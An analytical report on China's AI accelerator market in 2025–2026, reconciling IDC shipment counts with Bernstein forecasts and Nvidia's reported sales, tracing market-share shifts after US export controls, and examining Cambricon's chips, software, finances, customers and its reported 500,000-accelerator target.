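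TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported that the first H200s reached China in the following quarter. They brought in less than $890 million, which would pay for at most 89,000 chips even at the H20's lowest price. The H200 is a stronger product and the quarter ran until 26 July, so surely fewer had arrived by the end of June. At least 589,000 of IDC's 678,000 accelerators must therefore have been chips other than H200s.

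This weakens the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that Bernstein's December 2025 forecast is out of date. Bernstein made it before the H200 licences, and a large legal trade in H200s would have made its Nvidia figure too low, but no such trade developed. Based on the sales that Nvidia reports, $2.0 billion for the year still looks reasonable, perhaps even high. The forecast may well be out of date for AMD and the smaller Chinese makers, but for Nvidia the mismatch is between IDC's count and the company's own accounts.

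Old stock could account for part of the difference. A Chinese distributor might buy H20s in one year and deliver them in servers the next. If IDC records an accelerator when the server ships, the chip would appear in 2026 although Nvidia booked the sale in 2025. The $4.6 billion of Hopper chips sold in the quarter to April 2025 would be 350,000 to 460,000 H20s at Epoch AI's prices, so leftovers on that scale are conceivable. But accelerators have been scarce in China, and a buyer with hundreds of thousands of them would have had little reason to store them for a year. Unsold H20s in Nvidia's own warehouses can't explain the difference, because selling them to China would have shown up as Hopper shipments.

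Indirect purchases could be larger. In the quarter when no Hopper chips went to China, Nvidia took in $4.55 billion from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong. That figure covers all products, including PC graphics cards, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters. Some of the money probably paid for data-centre chips that Chinese companies installed abroad. If the next quarter was similar, the two quarters would total about $9.1 billion, or $13,400 for each of IDC's 678,000 accelerators. That would be enough to pay for IDC's total only if nearly all of it went on accelerators and IDC counted chips that Chinese companies run outside China, and neither is likely.

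Other chips may reach China through intermediaries. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, so its China figure would not include a server that a Taiwanese manufacturer builds and a trader later moves into China. Southern Metropolis Daily notes that Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, cannot enter China through compliant channels. If IDC's count includes the B200 and B300, they must have come by other routes or gone to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A tally of official sales would also miss chips that arrive by such routes, which would explain Eric Xu's remark that Nvidia's Chinese share is hard to count.

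IDC may also define an accelerator more broadly than Bernstein does. Nvidia sells workstation and PC graphics cards that can run AI models, some for far less than an H20. If Chinese buyers put such cards into servers and IDC counted them, units would be high relative to revenue. The very low implied price for the smaller Chinese makers is also consistent with a broader definition.

The mismatch between IDC's count and Nvidia's reported sales seems to predate 2026. IDC's figure of 678,000 was a fall of 44%, which means that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million accelerators in the first half of 2025. The $4.6 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to April covers well under half of those, and the ban on the H20 took effect that April. Sales in the first weeks of January and stock from 2024 could account for some of the remaining 750,000 or so, but hardly all of them. IDC seems to include Nvidia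 products in both years that are not in Nvidia's reported data-centre sales to China. A wide definition or indirect supply would produce this gap every year, whereas a leftover stock of H20s would run out.

Choosing between indirect supply and a broad definition is harder. Morgan Stanley estimates in a research note of 8 October, cited by Southern Metropolis Daily, that China will meet 45% of its own demand for AI chips in 2026. This is well below IDC's 64% for Chinese makers, and even further below the roughly 80% that Bernstein expected. If Morgan Stanley measured value, and if its market is the same as IDC's, foreign suppliers would have 36% of the units and 55% of the money, and their average accelerator would cost a little over twice as much as a Chinese one. That would suggest expensive chips arriving indirectly rather than cheap graphics cards. But the newspaper does not say how Morgan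 Stanley defines self-sufficiency, and the estimate covers a full year. On the present evidence, the most likely explanation is a mixture of indirect supply and a broad definition, but only IDC's product list could show how much each contributes.

### How much the other makers' shares depend on Nvidia

IDC's Nvidia total is doubtful because it may be too broad. At $10,000 each, Bernstein's $2.0 billion a year would buy 100,000 Nvidia chips in six months. If that is the comparable number, the market shrinks to 1.43 million accelerators, and Huawei has 40% of units and Nvidia 7%. Those shares are much closer to the 50% and 8% that Bernstein forecast.

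If IDC is instead right and all 678,000 Nvidia accelerators were worth $10,000 each, Nvidia's sales at that rate would be $13.6 billion a year. Bernstein's figure for the market would rise from $24.2 billion to nearly $36 billion, and Nvidia would lead by value with 38% to Huawei's 34%.

| Vendor | IDC, by units | IDC with Nvidia at 100,000 | Bernstein, by value | Bernstein with Nvidia at $13.6 billion |
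|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 7% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| Cambricon | 5% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Hygon (with Sugon in the value columns) | 3% | 4% | 8% | 6% |

A different Nvidia total would raise or lower all four companies' shares in the same proportion, so their order would stay the same. T-Head is ahead of Cambricon by units and behind it by value whichever Nvidia figure is right.

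Counting only Chinese vendors avoids the problem. If Chinese makers shipped 64% of IDC's total, or about 1.285 million accelerators, Huawei accounted for 45% of those, T-Head 10%, Cambricon 7%, Kunlunxin 6% and Hygon 5%. DIGITIMES forecast that Huawei would have more than half the market. If it meant the market among Chinese vendors, Huawei's 45% is not far below that forecast. Some gap would be expected, because DIGITIMES leaves out the cheaper cards, which should make Huawei's share higher in its count.

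## How the shares moved as Nvidia's fell

According to IDC, Nvidia's share of the accelerators shipped in China fell from more than 60% in the first half of 2025 to 34% a year later. Huawei gained more than any other single company, but the other Chinese makers together gained more. Nvidia's decline began with US export controls. By the time the US allowed some sales again in the second half of 2025, the Chinese government was also impeding them.

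### From a claimed 95% to the H20

Accounts of Nvidia's decline usually start with a 95% market share. Tom's Hardware describes this as the share Nvidia claims to have had before the export controls, and 快科技 printed the same number for 2022. The figure is Nvidia's own and isn't based on any known count, so it gives a rough starting level but does not belong in a series with IDC's figures.

The US Commerce Department published the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that it could still export. Chinese customers could therefore keep buying from Nvidia, and it probably lost little market share from the first round of controls. The early controls also set back one of its Chinese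 rivals, Cambricon, which the US government blacklisted late in 2022. TrendForce cites reports of large-scale layoffs there in 2023.

On 17 October 2023 the department dropped its link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits. From then on, Chinese buyers had to choose between a deliberately weakened Nvidia chip and a local one.

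Pressure from Beijing began before the US government restricted the H20. On 30 December 2024, TrendForce recounted a Bloomberg report from that autumn that Chinese regulators had been advising companies not to buy the chip. The advice was not a ban, and Nvidia still sold $4.6 billion of Hopper chips in China in the quarter that ended in April 2025.

The shares for 2024 are poorly documented. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, a digest of two Chinese magazine articles from November 2024, reports that China added at least a million AI chips that year, 70% of them from Nvidia and 30% from Huawei. Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 66%. IDC (2025) put Huawei's share at 27% in 2024 and expected it to reach 40% by the end of 2025.

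The 2024 figures roughly agree about the two leaders, but they leave at most 7% of the market for everyone else, and ChinaTalk's split leaves nothing. In IDC's count for 2025, everyone else had 25%. The smaller makers could hardly have grown that fast, so the 2024 figures probably omit some of them or cover a narrower class of chip. Huawei's 27% is also hard to reconcile with IDC's count for 2025, which put Huawei at 20%, half of what IDC had expected for the end of that year. If the 27% and 20% were comparable, Huawei would have lost market share in a year when its shipments were growing quickly. Because of these mismatches, a comparison of the smaller makers can only start in 2025.

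### The H20 ban, the H200 and China's import approvals

Nvidia disclosed on 15 April 2025 that the US government required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in its second quarter, which ended in late July, and that Cambricon's revenue for the first half of the year had risen roughly 4,300% from a very small base.

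The US government changed course in July and granted H20 licences in August, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases more openly. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which added to the pressure from the "buy Chinese" directives.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Reuters reported on 30 January 2026 that Chinese regulators had cleared several companies, including DeepSeek and ByteDance, to buy it, but three days later Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*, wrote that no official announcement had followed. The US granted licences for small quantities in February. According to 劉, even a chip that meets the US rules needs Beijing's approval before a Chinese company can import it. The first H200s did not arrive until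 the quarter that began in late April.

Buyers also had to consider what either government might do next. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at Omdia, told Ma that Chinese internet companies were trying to buy Nvidia's advanced chips within the rules while supporting domestic processors as much as they could, because nobody knew whether the United States would restrict exports again. A company that has already lost access to the A100, the H800 and the H20 has good reason to keep a second supplier, even when Nvidia's chips are available.

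Nvidia's licensed sales hardly recovered when Washington relaxed its rules, but that doesn't establish that Chinese policy, rather than American, has driven the company's decline since mid-2025. The US government relaxed the rules only for older or weakened chips, and Nvidia's best products, the Blackwell generation, stayed off limits throughout. Beijing gives up much less by turning away an H20 than it would by turning away a B300, so the poor sales of permitted chips don't show how Chinese regulators or buyers would have treated an offer of the best ones.

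Chinese policy has since moved further towards domestic chips. In early September 2026 the industry ministry published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 accelerators and more work to adapt them to Chinese chips, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. In June, a Tencent executive told the newspaper that the company would bring in more domestic chips in the second half of the year. Any effect of the plan or of Tencent's additional chips would appear only in counts that run beyond June 2026.

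### IDC's count for 2025

Reuters published IDC's totals for 2025 on 1 April 2026, in a story that Khaleej Times carried. Of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, Nvidia supplied around 2.2 million, Chinese vendors 1.65 million and AMD 160,000. Reuters lists 265,000 cards for T-Head and Tom's Hardware lists 256,000, probably because someone transposed two digits. The difference changes T-Head's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

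For three smaller makers Reuters gave percentages of the Chinese total, which convert as follows:

> Hygon: 5% of 1.65 million = about 83,000 cards, or 2.1% of the whole market
>
> MetaX: 4% = 66,000 cards, or 1.6%
>
> Iluvatar CoreX: 3% = about 50,000 cards, or 1.2%

Rounding could move each of these figures by about 8,000 cards. Subtracting the cards of these three companies and of Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon from the Chinese makers' 1.65 million leaves roughly 143,000, or 3.6% of the market, for all other Chinese makers combined. The best-known companies that may be in this group are Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame. Ma's article also includes two start-ups, Sunrise and Tsingmicro, in a list of at least nine Chinese companies that had each passed 10,000 chips in orders.

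Moore Threads is the only company in this group whose growth can be estimated. If Reuters listed the largest vendors in order of shipments, Moore Threads shipped fewer cards in 2025 than Iluvatar CoreX, which shipped 50,000. Moore Threads shipped at least 50,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, so its half-year shipments would have at least doubled from their 2025 average.

### The full year 2025 beside the first half of 2026

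The table compares a full year with half a year, so only the shares are comparable, not the numbers of cards. The 2026 figures for AMD and for the other Chinese makers are less certain than the rest because they depend on one industry review's estimate that Chinese companies had 64% of the market.

| Vendor | Shipped in 2025 | Unit share, 2025 | Unit share, January to June 2026 | Change in percentage points |
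|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 34% | −21 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% | +8 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | about 2% | −2 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | 4% | +1 |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Other Chinese makers | about 258,000 | 6% | about 17% | +11 |

T-Head's share is almost unchanged. It shipped 133,000 accelerators in six months, half of its 2025 total, and shipments across the whole market were also half of their 2025 total. Cambricon shipped 90,000 to 100,000 in the same six months, about four fifths of its 2025 total, and Kunlunxin shipped at least 60% of its own. Cambricon has therefore moved ahead of Kunlunxin, with which it tied in 2025, although the published ranges are wide enough that the gap could be close to zero.

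The other Chinese makers show the largest gain in the table, but it is also the least reliable. It would mean that companies that shipped 258,000 cards in all of 2025 shipped around 340,000 in the next six months. The combined share of AMD and these makers is more reliable, because it can be calculated from the named vendors' figures without the 64%. It rose from 10% to 19%, slightly more than Huawei's share did. Some of that rise could come from a change in what IDC counts, for instance if it began to cover more small vendors or cheaper cards in 2026.

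A full-year share also hides movement within the year. It is an average centred on the start of July 2025, and the newer count is centred on the start of April 2026, so the table covers about nine months of change. Nvidia's share must have fallen by more than 21 points over a full year.

### Reconstructing the first half of 2025

Reuters reported how much shipments had changed from a year earlier, so the figures for the first half of 2025 can be worked out backwards:

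> Shipments in the first half of 2025 = shipments in the first half of 2026 ÷ (1 + growth rate)

A fall of 44%, for example, means dividing the later figure by 0.56. The last column shows how much rounding in the growth rates could change the result. For the non-GPU class, "nearly 80%" is taken as anything from 75% to 80%.

| Group | First half of 2026 | Reported change | First half of 2025 | Range from rounding |
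|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | −44% | 1.211 million | 1.200 to 1.222 million |
| All GPUs | 991,000 | −26% | 1.339 million | 1.330 to 1.348 million |
| Non-GPU accelerators | 1.016 million | nearly +80% | 564,000 | 564,000 to 581,000 |
| Whole market | 2.008 million | | 1.904 million | 1.895 to 1.929 million |

Nvidia's share works out at 64% (1.211 million of 1.904 million), with a range of 62% to 64.5%. All other GPU makers together shipped about 130,000 (1.339 million minus 1.211 million), and a year later they shipped about 310,000 (991,000 minus 678,000). The earlier figure could be anywhere from 109,000 to 148,000, because subtracting one large rounded number from another magnifies the error. Even at the top of that range, shipments more than doubled.

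In February 2026, Ma reported IDC's own figures for the period as over 1.9 million units, with Nvidia at about 62% and Chinese chips at about 35%. The total matches the reconstruction and Nvidia's share falls at the bottom of the range, so the growth rates and the older count appear to describe the same market. The match doesn't rule out a change of coverage in 2026, because the reconstruction would still come out at 1.9 million if IDC had added vendors without revising the previous year's total.

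Ma also reports IDC's estimate that the Chinese market for servers with AI chips was worth $16 billion in that half-year. If all 1.2 million Nvidia units had been H20s at $10,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, the chips alone would have cost $12 billion. At the 38% premium that Epoch AI cites for a complete H100 server, the servers would have cost nearly $17 billion, more than the whole market, even without counting servers with Chinese chips. If the $16 billion and the 1.9 million units cover the same servers, many of the Nvidia products in IDC's count must be cheaper than an H20. For 2025, at least, this makes a broad definition of an accelerator a likelier explanation for IDC's large Nvidia totals than large indirect supplies of expensive chips.

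Subtracting first-half shipments from the 2025 total gives a rough figure for the second half. Reuters described Huawei's first-half shipments only as "more than 300,000", so Huawei's second-half figure is an upper limit.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 1.90 million | 2.11 million | 2.01 million |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million (64%) | 0.99 million (47%) | 0.68 million (34%) |
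| All Chinese makers | 0.67 million (35%) | 0.98 million (47%) | 1.29 million (64%) |
| Huawei alone | over 0.30 million (16% or more) | up to 0.51 million (24% or less) | 0.57 million (28%) |

Nvidia's share fell by 13 to 17 percentage points in each half-year, and the Chinese makers matched it in the second half of 2025. The fall looks steady, although the April 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 chip might have caused a sudden drop. Existing inventory may have softened the ban's effect. The ban would also have affected fewer of Nvidia's units if many of them were not H20s.

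The second-half figures are approximate because the annual totals are rounded. If Nvidia's "around 2.2 million" was really 2.15 million, for instance, its second-half share was about 45%. An error of that size would not change the direction in which the shares moved.

### Who gained the points Nvidia lost

Nvidia's share fell by about 30 percentage points from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Its lower shipments and its rivals' higher shipments contributed about equally. If the other vendors' shipments had stayed the same, Nvidia's drop from 1.21 million units to 678,000 would have cut its share from 64% to 49%. If Nvidia's shipments had stayed the same, the other vendors' growth would have cut its share to 48%. The two causes are linked, since some customers bought Chinese chips only because they could not get Nvidia's.

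In the reconstruction, makers of non-GPU accelerators gained 21 of the 30 points, as their share rose from 30% to 51%, and GPU makers other than Nvidia gained the remaining nine, going from 7% to 16%.

Huawei's part of the 21 points depends on the exact number behind "more than 300,000". If it was 300,000, Huawei started from 16% and gained 13 points, and if it was just under 400,000, Huawei started from 21% and gained eight. Its gain was therefore between a quarter and a little under half of Nvidia's loss, and larger than any other company's.

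Chinese companies took almost all of the nine points that went to GPU makers. IDC put Nvidia at 62% and Chinese chips at 35% in early 2025, which leaves about 3% for AMD and any other foreign supplier. A year later, their share was about 2%. AMD seems to have sold more in the second half of 2025 and then slipped back, since its 160,000 cards for the full year are well over twice 3% of the first-half market. Chinese GPU makers such as Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX went from perhaps 70,000 cards to about 270,000.

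Among the other non-GPU makers, Cambricon's share was two points above its 2025 level, Kunlunxin's was one point above, and T-Head's was unchanged. None of the reports gives these three companies' shipments for the first half of 2025 alone, so T-Head's share may have risen during 2025 and then levelled off. It is also unknown whether T-Head was one of the two Chinese suppliers whose shipments did not rise. The non-GPU makers other than Huawei together gained eight to 13 points over the year, and some of that gain must have gone to small companies that IDC does not name in its published figures.

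Measured in units, more than half of the market share Nvidia lost went to Chinese companies other than Huawei. 劉 writes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly complained that US policy forces American companies to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei.

These gains are in numbers of chips, and the gains in money may have been smaller. In IDC's counts, the Chinese share rose 23 points, from 41% for 2025 to 64% for the first half of 2026. In a Morgan Stanley note cited by Southern Metropolis Daily, China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rises only ten points, from 35% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. If Morgan Stanley measures value, many of the accelerators that replaced Nvidia's were cheap. Morgan Stanley expects a larger jump, to 68%, in 2027, when it thinks Chinese factories will be able to supply more advanced chips and more HBM.

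## Cambricon

Cambricon is near the top of both rankings of the smaller Chinese makers, with 5% of units in IDC's count and about 9% of the market by value in Bernstein's forecast. It is a listed company, so its accounts can be used to check both figures. It designs data-centre accelerators, pays other companies to manufacture them, and sells them as chips, cards and complete servers. That product line brought in 99.7% of its revenue in 2025, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026).

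### From phone processors to data centres

Chen Tianshi, a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, founded Cambricon on 15 March 2016 with a state-owned investor, Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan, according to the company's 2024 accounts. Chen, who is still chairman and chief executive, directly owned 28% of the shares at the end of September 2026, and the state investor owned 16%.

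Cambricon's early income came from licensing its processor designs to companies that built them into their own chips. Its most important customer was Huawei, which used the Cambricon 1A in its Kirin 970 phone chip in 2017. Licensing at one point made up more than 90% of revenue, according to AIX财经's *寒武纪：上半年暴赚23亿，下半年看交付* (2026). From the end of its partnership with Huawei until 2023, Cambricon's income came mainly from computing clusters for governments and state-owned companies.

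The company listed in Shanghai in July 2020 and kept losing money. In 2023 it lost 848 million yuan on revenue of 709 million, and spent more than one and a half times its revenue on research. It had been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since late 2022, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. Its business improved in 2024, when China's large internet companies began buying its data-centre chips in quantity.

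### The chips

Cambricon's processors are non-GPU accelerators, but the company describes them as general-purpose AI chips, meaning they can run many kinds of AI model. Cambricon wrote its own instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out. It uses this instruction set, called MLU, in all its chips, so a single software platform can serve the whole range. An ordinary processor's instructions mostly handle a few numbers at a time, but an AI processor's instructions can apply one operation to a whole block, which suits multiplying large grids of numbers. In its annual report, Cambricon claims a significant advantage over GPUs in performance and power consumption for AI, but gives no measurements to support this.

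The Siyuan 290 is the best documented of Cambricon's larger chips. TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometre process and that it has 32 gigabytes of HBM2, an older generation of HBM. Several of these chips can sit on one board and exchange data directly over MLU-Link, Cambricon's own connection. The link matters for large language models, which often need more than 32 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least five chips just to hold the parameters.

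The chips behind the recent growth are probably the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, but Cambricon's annual report doesn't confirm either. The newest data-centre products it lists are the 290 and the 370. Press reports on the newer chips rely on analysts and unnamed sources. TrendForce calls the 590 an upgraded 290 and cites an estimate that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes it on a process called N+2, also of the 7-nanometre class. The 590 reportedly entered volume production in the third quarter of 2024, which fits the sharp rise in sales that Cambricon's accounts show for the second half of that year. Cambricon has not published memory or speed figures for either chip, so any comparison with Nvidia's products relies on outside estimates.

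Cambricon has another generation of chips on the way, but 卜 (2026), in *寒武纪上半年营收、净利双双翻倍*, found no launch date for it in the company's half-year report. There are signs that a change of product has begun. In the first half of 2026, Cambricon wrote down its raw materials by almost 400 million yuan while buying large amounts of new material. AIX财经 reads this as old parts losing value because the chips they were meant for are being phased out.

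### Moving a model from Nvidia hardware

Developers rarely program an accelerator directly. They write in a framework such as the open-source PyTorch and call ready-made operations such as matrix multiplication. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch passes each operation to a routine written for CUDA. Cambricon's adapted version of PyTorch passes it to Cambricon's own mathematics library, and the company's driver runs the resulting MLU instructions on the chip. A model that uses only standard operations can therefore move from Nvidia to Cambricon hardware with few changes.

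The difficulty is code that developers have tuned by hand for CUDA. Someone has to replace it with a routine from Cambricon's library or rewrite it in BANG, the company's programming language, which compiles to MLU instructions. The rewritten code also has to be fast, and for training its results have to stay accurate over weeks of calculation on many chips. Cambricon has built tools for finding errors and slow spots in such runs.

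By June 2026 Cambricon had spent a total of 2.7 billion yuan on this software, against 3.24 billion on the data-centre chips themselves, according to AIX财经. This spending has helped Cambricon support some new Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, on the day of their release. Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models also run on its chips. But supporting a well-known model is easier than supporting whatever code a customer has, because Cambricon's engineers can do the work once for everyone.

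Most of this work has been for inference. Cambricon's report for the first half of 2026 mentions wider use of its technology for large-scale training, which AIX财经 interprets as the company's entry into the training market. The wording is vague and includes no model name or training cluster size, so it is weak evidence of a breakthrough.

### Revenue and profit

The figures below come from Cambricon's annual report and its third-quarter filing, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), with two additions. The split of 2024 into halves uses the first-half loss reported in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) and first-half revenue calculated from the growth rate of about 4,300% in the first half of 2025. The split of the first half of 2026 into quarters uses second-quarter figures from *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026).

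| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | about 65 | −533 |
| Second half of 2024 | about 1,110 | about 80 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1,111 | 355 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1,769 | 683 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,727 | 567 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,890 | 455 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,885 | 1,013 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3,111 | 1,298 |
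| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,531 | 1,404 |

The 4,300% year-on-year increase is so large in part because revenue started from only 65 million yuan. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was about 160% higher than in the previous half-year, which is still very fast growth. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said Cambricon had gone from "tiny to small" and attributed the growth to China's push for self-sufficiency (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia’s China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*).

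Cambricon's revenue in 2025 was 6.50 billion yuan, up 453%, and its profit of 2.06 billion yuan was its first for a full year. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was 9.53 billion yuan, up 107%, and profit was 3.71 billion yuan, up 131%. Government grants accounted for only about 3% of that nine-month profit, or 123 million yuan.

Cambricon's revenue growth within 2026 has been less dramatic than the year-on-year comparisons suggest. Revenue rose 53% in the first quarter from the quarter before, then 8% in the second and 14% in the third. Year-on-year growth increased from 76% in the second quarter to 104% in the third, mostly because of that 14% rise. A slight dip in revenue in the third quarter of 2025 added only about five percentage points to the third-quarter rate.

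The profit has also brought in little cash. Cambricon earned 3.71 billion yuan in the nine months, but its operations generated only 228 million yuan in cash because it was buying materials. Its inventory rose from 4.94 billion to 11.66 billion yuan, and its advance payments to suppliers rose from 0.74 billion to 3.04 billion. It covered much of the cost by giving suppliers promissory notes, and owed 4.97 billion yuan on them at the end of September. The company's liabilities rose from 12% to 32% of its assets (李, 2026, *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*).

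### Who buys

Five customers accounted for 88.66% of Cambricon's sales in 2025, down from 94.63% in 2024. The annual report does not name them but gives the amounts for four, and the third customer's amount can be calculated by subtraction.

| Customer in 2025 | Purchases (million yuan) | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1,703 | 26% |
| Second | 1,401 | 22% |
| Third | about 1,238 | 19% |
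| Fourth | 764 | 12% |
| Fifth | 655 | 10% |
| All others | about 737 | 11% |

Only the third customer is a long-standing partner. The company lists the other four as new in 2025, so almost 70% of that year's sales went to customers that had barely bought from it before.

*Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026) says that Chinese media identify ByteDance as the dominant buyer, and that the business magazine Caixin reported that ByteDance had pre-ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590 chips. Neither company has confirmed this. Peddie also writes that a single client accounted for roughly 80% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, which contradicts the annual report if "client" means the same thing in both. Eighty percent of that half-year's revenue would be 2.3 billion yuan, but the largest customer paid only 1.7 billion in the whole year.

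Both accounts could be right if ByteDance buys some of its chips through server makers. The annual report combines customers under common ownership, but it would count an independent server maker as a separate customer even if all its servers went to ByteDance. If ByteDance does buy this way, Cambricon would depend on it more than the 26% suggests. The 80% figure may instead be wrong or refer to another period.

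Cambricon has already been hurt by losing a dominant customer, when its licensing income from Huawei disappeared. Without its current largest customer, it would have had 26% less revenue in 2025 and, at its gross margin of 55%, about 940 million yuan less gross profit. Net profit would have fallen proportionally more, by nearly half, because research costs do not fall when a customer leaves.

The big internet companies have alternatives. ByteDance also orders from Huawei, and Alibaba, which Tom's Hardware lists among Cambricon's reported customers, owns the chipmaker T-Head. For now a shortage of accelerators protects Cambricon, since a buyer that left would struggle to find chips elsewhere. If supply catches up, the same few buyers will be able to bargain over price. Customers had prepaid only 141 million yuan at the end of September, about 1% of the value of Cambricon's inventory, so the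 company would be left with unused materials if orders fell.

### The target of 500,000 accelerators

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon was preparing to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. The figure came from people familiar with the matter, not from the company (Invezz, 2025). News reports described it as more than triple 2025 output, based on a Goldman Sachs estimate of 142,000. Cambricon later disclosed that it had made 127,673 chips and cards in 2025 and sold 117,436, so the target was more than four times its 2025 sales.

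The disclosed sales are within about 1% of the 116,000 that IDC counted, which is a good reason to trust IDC's figure for Cambricon in 2026 as well. (The annual report also lists 857,057 chips and cards in stock. These can hardly be data-centre accelerators, since AIX财经 puts the book value of all finished products in the warehouse at 85 million yuan in June 2026, or about 100 yuan each. They are more likely small, old chips for devices outside data centres.)

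IDC's 5% of the first-half market means 90,000 to 100,000 accelerators. That leaves at least 400,000 for the second half if Cambricon is to reach 500,000. Third-quarter revenue gives an idea of how much of this it has managed:

> First-half revenue per accelerator = 5,996 million yuan ÷ 90,000 to 100,000 = about 60,000 to 67,000 yuan
>
> Third-quarter shipments = 3,531 million yuan ÷ 60,000 to 67,000 yuan = about 53,000 to 59,000

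On this estimate, Cambricon shipped 143,000 to 159,000 accelerators in nine months. To meet the target, it would need to ship around 350,000 more in the last quarter, about six times as many as in the third, which will not happen. A much lower average price in the third quarter would mean more shipments, but the price would have to be implausibly low to make the target reachable, and Chinese accelerator prices were rising in 2026.

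Cambricon's own revenue goal implies sales of far fewer than 500,000 accelerators in 2026. An employee share scheme it published in July set the goal at 13.5 billion yuan, which is equivalent to 200,000 to 225,000 accelerators at first-half prices. To sell 500,000 for that amount, it would have to charge 27,000 yuan each, less than half of what it earned per accelerator in the first half. The goal may be cautious, since companies tend to set such goals at a level they expect to reach, but caution can't account for a gap of more than two to one.

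Bloomberg's sources may have described a goal that depended on manufacturing. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* gives the reported yield of the 590 and 690 as 20%, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cited limited HBM supplies as another reason for doubt at the time. The sources may also have meant chips entering production, which happens months before delivery. AIX财经 found that almost all of Cambricon's inventory in June consisted of raw materials and work in progress at outside manufacturers. If future chips cost as much to make as those sold in the first half, the 11.66 billion yuan of inventory in September would correspond to roughly 400,000 accelerators. Not all of that inventory can be combined into finished products, and newer chips probably cost more, but deliveries on the scale Bloomberg reported look more plausible for 2027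 than for 2026.

### Bernstein's forecast of $2.1 billion

Bernstein's $2.1 billion forecast for Cambricon has held up much better than the output target. At October's exchange rate of about 6.67 yuan to the dollar, the forecast equals 14.0 billion yuan. Cambricon had earned 9.53 billion yuan ($1.43 billion) by the end of September, so it needs about 4.5 billion yuan in the fourth quarter to meet the forecast, 27% more than it earned in the third.

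| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Revenue for the year | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Same revenue as the third quarter | 13.1 billion yuan | $1.96 billion |
| Growth of 13.5%, as in the third quarter | 13.5 billion yuan | $2.03 billion |
| Growth of 27% | 14.0 billion yuan | $2.1 billion |

Even with no growth, Cambricon would miss Bernstein's forecast by only 7%. The shortfall looks smaller in dollars because the yuan has risen since the forecast was made. At the August 2025 rate of about 7.15 yuan to the dollar, the forecast of $2.1 billion would have been 15.0 billion yuan, and the shortfall would be 13%. Either way, Cambricon's sales are close enough to the forecast that its 9% share by value depends far more on whether Bernstein was right about the other vendors.

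Cambricon's actual first-half revenue implies an average price of $9,000 to $10,000 per accelerator, still in the same range as Huawei's. The earlier estimate, which divided the revenue forecast by IDC's count, was about $11,100.

### Analysts' expectations and doubts

Several research firms expect Cambricon and Huawei to benefit most from Nvidia's retreat. In June 2026, TrendForce named the two as leaders of growth among domestic suppliers, Deng reported, and DIGITIMES also expected them to gain the most, according to Tom's Hardware. Demand and government policy support this view. Peddie writes that Huawei and Cambricon are the two companies on China's approved procurement list for AI hardware.

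Brokers who recommend the shares go further. In August, 中财网's *寒武纪存货82亿大增 AI算力H2业绩确定性高* (2026) reported one broker's forecast of revenue of 16.6 billion yuan in 2026, 31.5 billion in 2027 and 52 billion in 2028. The broker treated the growing inventory as preparation for demand and expected a new generation of chips to win market share. Its forecasts total about 100 billion yuan, which matches Cambricon's own goal for the three years. But the 2026 forecast now looks out of reach, since it would require fourth-quarter revenue of 7.1 billion yuan, twice that of the third quarter.

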